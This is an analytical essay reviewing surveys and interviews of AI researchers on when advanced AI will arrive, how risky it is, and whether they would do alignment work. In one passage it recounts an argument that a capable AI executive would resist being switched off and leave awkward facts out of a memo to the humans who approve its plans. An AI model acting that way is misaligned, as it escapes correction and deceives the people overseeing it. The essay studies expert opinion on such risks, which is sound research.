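None of these requires a machine that escapes human control. But the thirty years ran to 2053, and the pooled forecast in the same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so the typical respondent had little reason to dismiss the dangers of HLMI on the grounds that it would arrive after that period.

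The Delphi panel considered only the next five years but still rated dangerous capabilities level with the most severe risks. If expected dates were all that mattered, the two groups' results should have been the other way round. But the panellists were risk specialists who answered two years later, and they rated severity, whereas the researchers in 2023 rated concern. Concern also reflects how likely a harm is, and deepfakes already existed.

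More than 30% of respondents said each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more than half said so for six of them. Respondents did not have to choose between scenarios, so someone who called deepfakes an extreme concern could say the same about engineered viruses.

### Naming only one worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, below the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%).

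The team collected these answers in June and July 2024 and published a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the following March. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the answers predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding. It also reported that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks.

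O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3.4% as evidence that AI safety focuses too much on speculative, long-term dangers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answers, "our survey suggests not". The survey question doesn't support that conclusion, because a researcher who thinks about extinction every week but worries slightly more about malicious use would count only under malicious use. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI. Many researchers could hold that view and still name something else as their main worry.

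The low figure also depends on how the team categorized the answers. It counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the four categories account for at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. The total could be lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Merging categories would also raise the share for nearer harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Concerns about advanced AI therefore look less marginal when categories are combined, but they still do not rank first.

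### Rating scales and forced choices

Harms that nearly everyone finds fairly worrying do better on rating scales than in forced choices, which favour harms that some people find the most worrying. The three imaginary researchers below score their concern about each harm from 0 to 10.

| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Scored 7 or more by | Main worry of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
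| Deepfakes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Engineered viruses | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control over AI | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Deepfakes rank first among AI researchers' worries if an analyst counts high scores, but last if each researcher may name only one worry, even though the researchers' opinions are the same in both cases.

The University College London survey shows a similar pattern with real answers, because the same researchers ticked possible harms on a list and also answered an open question about what worried them most. Disinformation was the most popular item on the list, ahead of the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, a secondhand summary of a *Nature* article, puts the share who agreed that AI worsens misinformation at 77%. Only 8.8% named misinformation as their greatest worry. Part of the drop must come from the limit of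 one answer, and part may come from the lack of a list, since an open question picks up only what occurs to people at the time.

Choosing three risks from 24, as the Delphi panel did, falls between these methods because it counts people's second and third worries but still makes them leave others out. Choices are more useful to a government deciding where to spend a fixed budget, but ratings are better for finding out whether people who expect AGI soon worry more about it, because a researcher's rating of AGI doesn't depend on how they feel about deepfakes.

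### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI safety research has prioritized speculative, long-term risks over more immediate and unequally distributed ones. If researchers have a fixed amount of attention to divide among risks, we would expect those who take advanced AI most seriously to care less about harms that are already happening.

Their own data give some evidence against this. They asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining the term, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. But the first group was also more likely to name privacy, a present harm (5% against 2%), and chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. The same group was much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

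The shares naming privacy are still about 5% and 2% when the hype answers are removed, so the result is not explained by the many sceptics who chose hype as their one worry and could not also choose privacy. A weakness of the comparison is that people can think AGI is inevitable without expecting it soon, since they could be certain it will come in 2150. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the group probably includes enthusiasts as well as worried people.

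An experiment within the 2023 AI Impacts survey also bears on the claim. The question about giving AI safety research more priority included examples of such research, among them work on long-term existential risks. For a random part of the sample, Grace and colleagues added an example about reducing bias in AI models. This might have changed researchers' support if they saw the two kinds of work as competing, but it made no detectable difference. The evidence is weak, because bias was one example among several and respondents may have paid it little attention.

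The Delphi panel also put present and future dangers side by side in both of its lists, but a group result like this could hide two camps, one that cares only about advanced AI and another that cares only about disinformation. To check, analysts would need to compare individuals' ratings of each risk. Forced choices are less suitable because picking one risk leaves fewer picks for the others, which lowers the correlations between them. If everyone picks exactly three of 24 risks at random, the average correlation between any two risks is −1/23, or about −0.04. With two risks and one choice, it is −1, whatever people think.

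The AI Impacts scenario ratings do not have this problem. If researchers who were more concerned about advanced AI were less concerned about deepfakes or inequality, the ratings would show a negative correlation. A positive correlation would still leave part of the claim untested, because funders and journals have limited money and space, and could favour work on one kind of harm even if researchers care about both.

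### Importance, priority and nuclear war

The comparison with nuclear war comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its 327 respondents had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

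A narrow majority, 58%, agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The scale had no neutral point, and respondents were instructed to choose a side if they leaned even slightly, so both figures include some weak opinions.

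Neither answer shows how respondents rank AI against other world problems. Someone could think an AI catastrophe is plausible but nuclear war is much more likely. Respondents could also call AGI a significant priority without saying what should get less attention. The catastrophe question covered the rest of the century, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2080 could agree as easily as one who expected it in 2030.

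When Grace and colleagues did ask for a comparison, it was with other problems in AI. Their respondents generally thought alignment no more valuable to work on today, although 57% thought it harder than other problems in the field. They may have expected advanced AI too late for early work to pay off, but they might equally have thought the problem too hard to make progress on, or already well staffed. The survey did not ask them why. (Some researchers have explained in interviews why they put misuse or other global risks first.)

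Michael and colleagues also tested whether researchers know what others in their field think. After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of the field would agree with each one, choosing from five bands such as 20–40%. They often guessed wrong. They greatly overestimated how many researchers believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and underestimated how many wanted to draw more on neighbouring sciences. A survey is therefore a better guide to what the field worries about than one researcher's impression.

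Researchers may misjudge one another's expected dates too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", although respondents' dates varied widely.

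## Interviews with AI researchers on expected dates and alignment work

Researchers who want society to do more safety research may not want to do that research themselves. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, asked AI researchers about this in February and March 2022, and asked the same people when they expected AGI. The 97 interviews are the most direct evidence on whether researchers who expect AGI sooner are more willing to work on alignment. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concluded that they are. However, only 50 people gave usable answers on both willingness and whether AGI would ever arrive, and just five of those thought it never would. (The document bears the date February 2022, evidently a slip for 2023, because it reports a follow-up from July 2022.)

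### How the interviews worked

Gates found 92 of the interviewees through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. *Interviews*, the project's web page, describes them as randomly selected, which is more accurate for the people invited than for those who accepted. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those emailed took part, and thought the sample favoured friendly people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the payment. The email mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so existing concern about AI safety probably motivated few people to take part.

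Gates (2022) chose the other five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes them as mostly senior researchers whose opinions on safety seemed particularly useful, and says they had thought about alignment an unusual amount. The 97 interviewees had an average age of about 31, and 38 were PhD students.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked interviewees what excited and worried them about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Gates then gave a short speech about progress in AI, explaining that deep learning had taken off in 2012 and that ten years later OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write text, translate, and do some programming and mathematics. Gates added that with continued money, talent and better hardware, AI might one day be able to do all current human jobs, including those of chief executives and scientists,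 and asked whether this would ever happen and, if so, when. The speech may have encouraged earlier dates, but everyone heard roughly the same one, so it is unlikely to have created differences between interviewees.

Gates then gave two arguments that such AI is dangerous. The first, the alignment argument, is that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to". Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out that programmers struggle to express such goals mathematically. The second argument concerns instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to prevent that. The AI chief executive might, for instance, leave awkward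 facts out of a memo to the humans who must approve its plans.

Interviewees said what they thought of each argument. Gates then asked some of them whether they would work on alignment research, and asked some whether the conversation had changed their minds. 83 people agreed to share anonymised transcripts, which also supplied material for a later survey on why experts disagree about AI risk.

To quantify the conversations, a colleague, with some help from Gates, tagged common answers in the transcripts, using tags such as "valid" for someone who accepted an argument. Maheen Shermohammed then did the statistical analysis.

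### The dates they gave

Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would arrive. Many were unsure when, and 21 gave more than one answer. The table counts each person once. Anyone who gave a very wide range is in the row for wide ranges, and everyone else is in the row for the soonest date they mentioned.

| Expected arrival of AGI | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
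| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 9 |
| Very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 |

Gates asked about replacing all human jobs. The AI Impacts survey reported in the same year gave a date of 2164 for automating every occupation, which is well inside the most common band in the table. These dates look late compared with the survey's date for HLMI, which was 2060.

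Interviewees who thought AGI would never arrive most often said they could not see current progress leading to it. Another interviewee said that what people count as AI had "changed dramatically over the past 50 years", a point that applies to any long-range forecast.

Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date. Gates and Shermohammed checked four of those nine transcripts, and in each one "never" came first. Some researchers apparently moved from "never" to a number of years during a forty-minute conversation, which suggests that they had no settled expectation beforehand.

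### Interest in alignment work

Of the 97 interviewees, 51 gave a usable answer about working on alignment. Three already did, 13 expressed interest, usually with conditions, and 35 said no. Interest was highest among people who expected AGI within 50 years and fell with later expected dates. Those who expected it in more than 200 years showed about as little interest as those who thought it would never come. People who gave a very wide range of dates fell in between, at 38% (5 of 13), but if two of those five had said no, the figure would have been 23%.

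All three people who already worked on alignment expected AGI within 50 years. Three people picked at random from everyone who answered the timing question would all expect it that early only about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. Expecting AGI early may have led them into the field, or they may have adopted earlier dates after joining it, from colleagues or from reading about the subject.

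At the other extreme, nobody who thought AGI would never arrive was interested in alignment research. This is partly a matter of logic, since there is little reason to spend a career making safe a machine that will never exist. It would still be useful to know how firm the result is. The published proportions are detailed enough to recover the number of people behind them:

| | Interviewed | Usable answer on alignment work | Interested or already doing it | Share of usable answers |
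|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive | 73 | 45 | 16 | 36% |
| AGI will never arrive | 21 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Accepted the alignment argument | 55 | 37 | 12 | 32% |
| Did not accept it | 40 | 13 | 4 | 31% |

The AGI rows leave out three people whose answers the tagger could not classify, one of whom had said no to alignment work. The rows for the argument leave out two people.

### Could five refusals be chance?

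Suppose that interest in alignment work has nothing to do with whether someone believes AGI will arrive. The five sceptics would then be like five people drawn at random from the 50 in the first two rows, of whom 34 were uninterested. The chance that the first one drawn is uninterested is 34 in 50. That leaves 33 uninterested people among 49, and so on:

34/50 × 33/49 × 32/48 × 31/47 × 30/46 ≈ 0.13

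Even if belief in AGI had no real link to interest in alignment work, all five sceptics would be uninterested about 13% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they treat a result as more than chance. Gates and Shermohammed also listed every pair of answers to their main questions whose correlation passed a looser threshold of 10%, and this pair was not on the list.

None of the five sceptics was willing to work on alignment, but a sample this small is compatible with considerable interest among sceptics in general. If 45% of all sceptics were willing, a sample of five would still include no willing person about 5% of the time. That 45% is higher than the 36% observed among interviewees who did expect AGI. The interviews are therefore consistent with equal interest in the two groups, despite the large difference in observed shares.

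The 13% figure applies only to the comparison between "will arrive" and "never". The decline in interest across the dated groups is more informative, because expecting AGI in 150 years does not logically require someone to refuse. Gates and Shermohammed described this decline from a chart and did not report a test of it. They called it a good sanity check of the data, meaning that they would have expected it.

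### Missing answers and uncertain tags

Few sceptics appear in the comparison because Gates tended not to ask them about alignment work, to avoid frustrating people who had just dismissed the idea. About 62% of those who expected AGI gave a usable answer, compared with 24% of those who did not. Skipping the question deprived the study of much of its evidence. If Gates had asked three more sceptics and all of them had declined, the 13% would have fallen to about 4%.

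The missing answers can also make the result look stronger than it is. Gates and Shermohammed reported that 22% of the people who thought AGI would happen were interested, and none of those who thought it would not. These percentages count people whom Gates never asked as having said no. The same calculation on all 94 people gives a chance of only about 1%, but 44 of their answers were never recorded.

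Selection could also have made the link look weaker than it is. If Gates mainly asked the sceptics who seemed most open to the subject, the other 16 were probably even less interested. It's hard to know how much this affected the results, because Gates also asked the question more often in later interviews, so some sceptics may have been asked only because they were interviewed late.

The tags may also be biased, because the tagger could see each person's other answers and nobody systematically checked the tags. An answer such as "maybe, but I'd have to learn more" could count as interest or as a polite refusal. A tagger who had just read that someone expected AGI in 20 years might tag that answer as interest, but tag the same words from a sceptic as a refusal. The numbers are so small that counting one of the five sceptics as interested would have made the shares 20% and 36%, a much less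 striking difference.

The rule for classifying people who changed their minds also makes a link more likely to appear. Shermohammed counted anyone who ever said AGI would happen as a believer, including the nine who had also said "never". People willing to abandon "never" during a conversation may also be open to new research topics, and counting them as believers leaves only the firmest sceptics in the other group.

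Gates asked about willingness to work on alignment in several ways. Gates asked some interviewees what would motivate them to work on it, which makes a conditional yes likely, and asked others what they had already done. Some said they did work on safety, meaning privacy, fairness or other issues with current systems, and the analysis counted their answers as no.

### Accepting the arguments

Belief that AGI will arrive was more clearly related to accepting the arguments about its dangers. Among 92 people, the correlation between expecting AGI and accepting the alignment argument was 0.28, and a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. That correlation and the published totals imply that 46 of the 72 people who expected AGI accepted the argument (64%), compared with 6 of the 20 who did not expect it (30%). This comparison is more reliable than the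 one about willingness because Gates put the argument to nearly every interviewee.

Of the 52 people who accepted the argument, 46 (88%) also expected AGI, so Gates described belief in AGI as roughly a prerequisite for concern about AI risk. The six exceptions held a consistent view, because someone can agree that a highly intelligent machine would be dangerous but doubt that anyone will ever build one.

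Among people who expected AGI, the date made no consistent difference. Those who expected it within 50 years or in more than 200 years accepted the alignment argument more often than those who said 50 to 200 years, but the 50-to-200-year group agreed most with the argument about instrumental incentives. People who gave any date were more likely to accept both arguments than people who gave a very wide range or said "never", so believing that AGI will come seems to matter more than the date.

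In the lower half of the table, people who rejected the alignment argument were about as willing to work on alignment as those who accepted it (31% and 32%). These shares again leave out missing answers. If everyone without an answer counts as uninterested, the shares fall to 10% and 22%, and acceptance seems to matter. Gates had expected interest in alignment work to reflect sympathy for the arguments, but concluded that it mostly did not. Some researchers might find the problem technically interesting without thinking it dangerous, while others might see a danger but consider the work someone else's job.

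Expected dates and willingness to do alignment work may also have common causes, such as familiarity with AI safety. Among people with usable answers, 37% of those who had heard of AI safety were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 10% of those who had not. The second group has only about ten people, so this difference is no more reliable than the one for sceptics. The kind of institution people work at may be another common cause. Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to expect AGI and to accept both arguments. Gates and Shermohammed compared several hundred pairs of characteristics and opinions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a dozen or more would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The link between university rank and accepting both arguments is among the stronger ones, but it still needs to be tested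 on a new sample.

### Why researchers declined

*Interviews* reports that people gave mostly practical reasons for refusing alignment work. They had other research priorities, interests and skills, or held positions that did not suit it. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first, and others felt they were too far from the front of the field to contribute. Almost all of those who were interested wanted to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive.

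Gates suspected that many interviewees had in effect heard a question about their own circumstances: "Do I have enough research flexibility to work on an alignment-related project". The advice that followed was to offer researchers concrete problems close to their existing work instead of general philosophical arguments. (Surveys of people trying to enter the field have since measured such barriers more directly.)

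These reasons suggest that expected dates and willingness to work on alignment could be related even if fear plays no part. Someone who thinks today's methods lead to AGI will tend to expect it sooner, and can see how their own skills might help make it safe. A researcher who expects AGI in 200 years, from methods nobody has invented, has no obvious place to start. Ng had the same difficulty, and seven interviewees said they would need to know what type of AGI was coming before they could think about its safety.

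Seventeen researchers said misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI, and eleven said AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks facing humanity. Both figures are minimums, because Gates did not ask everyone to compare risks and these researchers raised the subject themselves.

Interviewees who rejected the alignment argument rarely did so because of timing. Some expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, or to catch dangerous behaviour in testing. Some thought designers would avoid giving a system a goal that led to such behaviour. Others said that alignment need not be perfect, or that humans also have conflicting aims and society copes with them. One interviewee doubted that GPT-3 was coherent enough to be a threat, and asked whether being able to imitate many personalities would "interfere with its ability to create and execute plans".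 All of these objections would still apply if advanced AI were expected sooner, though a capable system that behaved badly might answer several of them.

### What they did afterwards

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants. Gates did not email the other 11 because they had agreed in advance to share their transcripts. Of the 86, 82 (95%) replied. Among those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

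None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven had said no, and the other five had given no usable answer. Among the people who had said no and later replied, 25% reported a new action. At that rate, about three of the 11 interested people who replied would have reported one.

If stated interest had no relation to later action, all 11 researchers who expressed interest would report nothing new about 8% of the time. By the same method, this is stronger evidence of a relation than the result for the five sceptics. Yet few people would conclude that expressing interest makes a researcher less likely to act, which is a good reason not to read too much into the sceptics' result either.

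This has several ordinary explanations. Almost all the people who reported new actions had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, so they had more to learn. Five months is also a short time to change research topics, particularly for someone who first wants to learn more and find a suitable problem. A "new action" could be something small that involved no alignment research, such as mentioning the subject to a colleague.

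Politeness may also explain some of the interest. Gates offered payment and believed that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee "substantially influences openness to discussion". It takes little effort to tell a friendly interviewer that alignment sounds interesting, so willingness in an interview is weak evidence of what someone will do. Researchers who expect earlier dates could express more interest in alignment without being any more likely to work on it.

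The people who did not accept the alignment argument were more likely than those who did to report a lasting effect on their beliefs, though the question did not ask whether their beliefs had moved towards concern or away from it. But those who had accepted the argument were more likely to report a new action, at about 19% compared with about 9% of the rest.

Gates concluded that knowing when someone expects AGI does not help predict whether a conversation will affect them. People who put AGI more than 200 years away were less likely to report lasting effects or new actions, but some who said it would never come did report new actions. Whether people said at the time that they had changed their mind was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect.

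### Interviews with safety experts

Gates spoke mostly to researchers outside AI safety, a few months before ChatGPT was released. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people working in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024, on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI. He asked them when they expected human-level AI, defined as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a human. He also asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe.

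McLean asked the same 17 people about expected dates and risk, but he presented their answers separately and did not report whether the two were related. With so few people, he could have detected only a very strong relation. All of them were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, so the sample includes no real sceptics for comparison. McLean could not find anyone available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early organisation in the field that several participants criticised.

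The interviews are more useful for showing how people who already work on safety reason about time. Ajeya Cotra thought researchers should put more effort into black-box evaluations, which test a system for dangerous behaviour from the outside, as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. She thought black-box evaluations might provide up to 85% of what is needed. She thought interpretability could provide more but depended on breakthroughs, and said, "I don't think we necessarily have the time." Her expected date affected which safety work she favoured, although she would probably have favoured some kind anyway.

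Others gave reasons that depended less on dates. Seven participants expected the first human-level AI to resemble improved versions of the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought researchers should prepare for the familiar kind however likely it was, because they could already study language models but not a system nobody had designed. Similarly, Evan Hubinger thought theory had been the best option when no capable general-purpose models existed, but that empirical work "looks really good right now". This fits what Gates's interviewees asked for, since researchers find more concrete problems to work on as models improve. That may make them more willing to do the work even if they are no more worried.

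Daniel Filan was reluctant to give a precise date, but he thought human-level AI was possible within ten years and said, "It would be pretty weird if we were more than a hundred years away." In Gates's interviews, nine people gave no date sooner than 200 years. The difference could be due to different definitions, another year or two of progress, or the rarity of safety experts among people who expect AGI in two centuries.

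Concern did not always depend on a forecast. Holly Elmore said she would assume AI could cause problems unless she could show that it couldn't. Jamie Bernardi favoured caution because AI might destabilise the world, whatever form a catastrophe took. Someone who reasons in either way could change their expected date by ten years without becoming much more or less worried.

The experts also disagreed about what to fear, and some agreed with the interviewees who had put misuse first. Seven found a takeover by misaligned AI plausible to some degree, but two argued against it. One of them, Alex Turner, thought AI might take over only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and the chance of extreme and permanent inequality at about 5%. A question about existential catastrophe would combine those two dangers, although the early arrival of advanced AI has a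 less obvious bearing on inequality than on a takeover.

McLean could not have repeated Gates's test, because the interviewees already worked on safety. AI Impacts also ran a series of interviews, but its core questions were about the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the evidence for that risk, not expected dates or willingness to work on alignment. Neither of the later series shows whether Gates's result still holds now that many more researchers expect AGI within their own careers, though other researchers may have tried to repeat the test on a small scale.

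## Studies of why experts disagree about AI risk

Gates's interviews suggest that experts who agree on when advanced AI will arrive would often still disagree about the risk, since few interviewees rejected the alignment argument because of timing. Other researchers have since studied the disagreement itself by asking experts which objections they accept, having worried and sceptical forecasters question each other, and analysing the arguments of podcast guests.

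### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* during a fellowship at Cambridge ERA:AI, a programme for AI safety research. Field took common objections to AI safety from Gates's transcripts and turned them into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table gives seven of the statements, slightly shortened, with the share who agreed and the average rating in each group.

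| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
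| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The statement in the first row combines a claim about when AGI will arrive with a claim about whether the date matters. The responses therefore don't establish that safety researchers expect AGI sooner than other experts do, although they seem to show this. Russell expected superintelligent AI to be decades away and would still have disagreed with the statement, as would someone who expects AGI in five years and thinks that is soon enough to need attention. Readers cannot infer from a rating when a respondent expects AGI or how much the date affects their worry.

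The second row is closer to a question about timing, because people who think existing methods can produce AGI have reason to expect it earlier. Safety researchers agreed more than the other groups did that existing methods can produce it. Among all respondents, 58% did not agree that AGI was too far away to worry about, but only 27% thought existing methods could produce it, so at least 31% held neither view.

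Many respondents also treated catastrophic risk as a separate question from AGI. 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 119%. They may have been thinking of disasters that don't require AGI, such as the misuse of weaker systems. One respondent said that talk of rogue AI obscures the harms of fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

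The group averages come from few people. Every average for safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven (1.86 is 13/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only about seven of them answered. The other averages are consistent with 55 academics and 14 people in industry. On the first statement, the 1.32-point gap between safety researchers and academics is about two and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups this small. The 0.25-point gap between academics and industry is smaller than its standard error and may be due to chance.

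Selection bias is a bigger problem than chance in the safety researchers' answers. Most of these researchers came from the same fellowship as Field. People apply to such a programme because they already think AI risk deserves attention, so a sample recruited there is almost certain to reject the view that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about".

Field found most of the other respondents among researchers with NeurIPS papers, and wrote to about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Roughly 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email took part. Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. If so, the true share of the profession that considers AGI too distant to worry about is probably above 42%.

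### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field found that people who agreed with one sceptical statement tended to agree with others, and described two clusters of belief. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they think warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so they think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

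The clusters are of statements, and the experts themselves may not form two camps. The correlations would look much the same if experts were spread evenly between the two views, with most somewhere in the middle. If half the respondents had chosen 1 and half 5, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) would have been 2. For the three "tool" statements it was between 1.07 and 1.32, which means few pairs of experts can have been at opposite ends of the scale. Field drew a link between two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25. At 0.25, two beliefs share only about 6% of their variation.

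The tool view is one possible explanation for scepticism, and it has little to do with timelines. A person who thinks AI will remain a tool has no more reason to fear a takeover in 2030 than in 2100. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are independent, and that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives." Changing when that person expects advanced AI would not affect this objection, but the arrival of systems that pursue their own goals might.

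Field's network of correlated beliefs also includes respondents' preferred timelines, measured by a question about when "we should build AGI", rather than their expected timelines. Respondents who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to hold the tool view. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that people can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

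The paper reports no question asking respondents when they expected AGI to exist, so its result about preferred timelines does not support the conclusion that people who expect AGI soon worry less. Field calls the relation between preferred timelines and views on risk one of the strongest in the data, but it would be surprising if the two were unrelated, because people who think a technology is dangerous tend to want it later, and people who think it is safe see less reason to wait.

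### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field also tested whether sceptics knew the ideas they were rejecting. Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence (the idea behind Gates's argument about instrumental incentives) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). Those who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

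A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity and belief share about 5% of their variation. The few safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of this correlation. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. Given the averages in the table, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference to belief among academics or among people in industry. Calculating the correlation for academics alone would test this.

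Even if familiarity with AI safety research and concern about AI were related among academics, either could influence the other. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, so teaching the concepts might change minds. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, while those who think AGI is remote have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Their unfamiliarity could then result from their long timelines and low concern.

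The paper is inconsistent about how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% had. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it "well" or "fairly well", and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it, so the share who had heard of it is larger than 21%.

Some respondents also seemed to accept an idea without knowing the term for it well. About half agreed that advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew that term well.

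### The reading test

To test whether arguments changed minds, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts and asked them to rate the same nine statements before and after reading it. One, by Russell, was about why AI might not do what people want. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mostly about other technologies. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near-future scenario. The last, for comparison, was a Wired news article about preventing the misuse of AI and did not mention AGI or existential risk.

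Ratings moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The texts had similar effects, though respondents found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews that single arguments rarely shift.

The test was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, a comparison between two groups of 22 would miss a real half-point difference more often than not. People who have just rated a statement may also repeat their answer to appear consistent, which would hide some of the effect.

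Aschenbrenner's text comes closest to a test of expected dates, because its scenario depends on rapid progress. Some respondents' written objections seem to be aimed at exactly that. One compared its reasoning to predicting human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. Another wrote that trends "cannot be used to predict the future". Readers who rejected the early date would have had no reason to become more worried because of it, so the result cannot show how they would react if they believed it. (Larger randomised tests on members of the public come closer to answering this.)

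### Forecasts of extinction before 2100

When forecasters estimate both when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, it is easier to separate the effect of timelines from the effect of beliefs about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them.

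The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters also expected AGI later than most AI specialists do. They put the chance of AGI at about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Under the question's terms, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge whether AGI existed.

Under the earlier formula for risk by a deadline, these dates can explain only part of the gap. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk by their 75% chance of AGI by 2100 gives a risk of about 0.5% once AGI exists. Even if the AI experts had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2100, their risk given arrival would still have been 3%, six times as high. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of dates, because AGI that arrives in 2090 leaves little time for a catastrophe before the deadline. But even if only half of the superforecasters'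 75% were for dates that left enough time, their risk would rise to only about 1%, and the experts' would still be three times as high.

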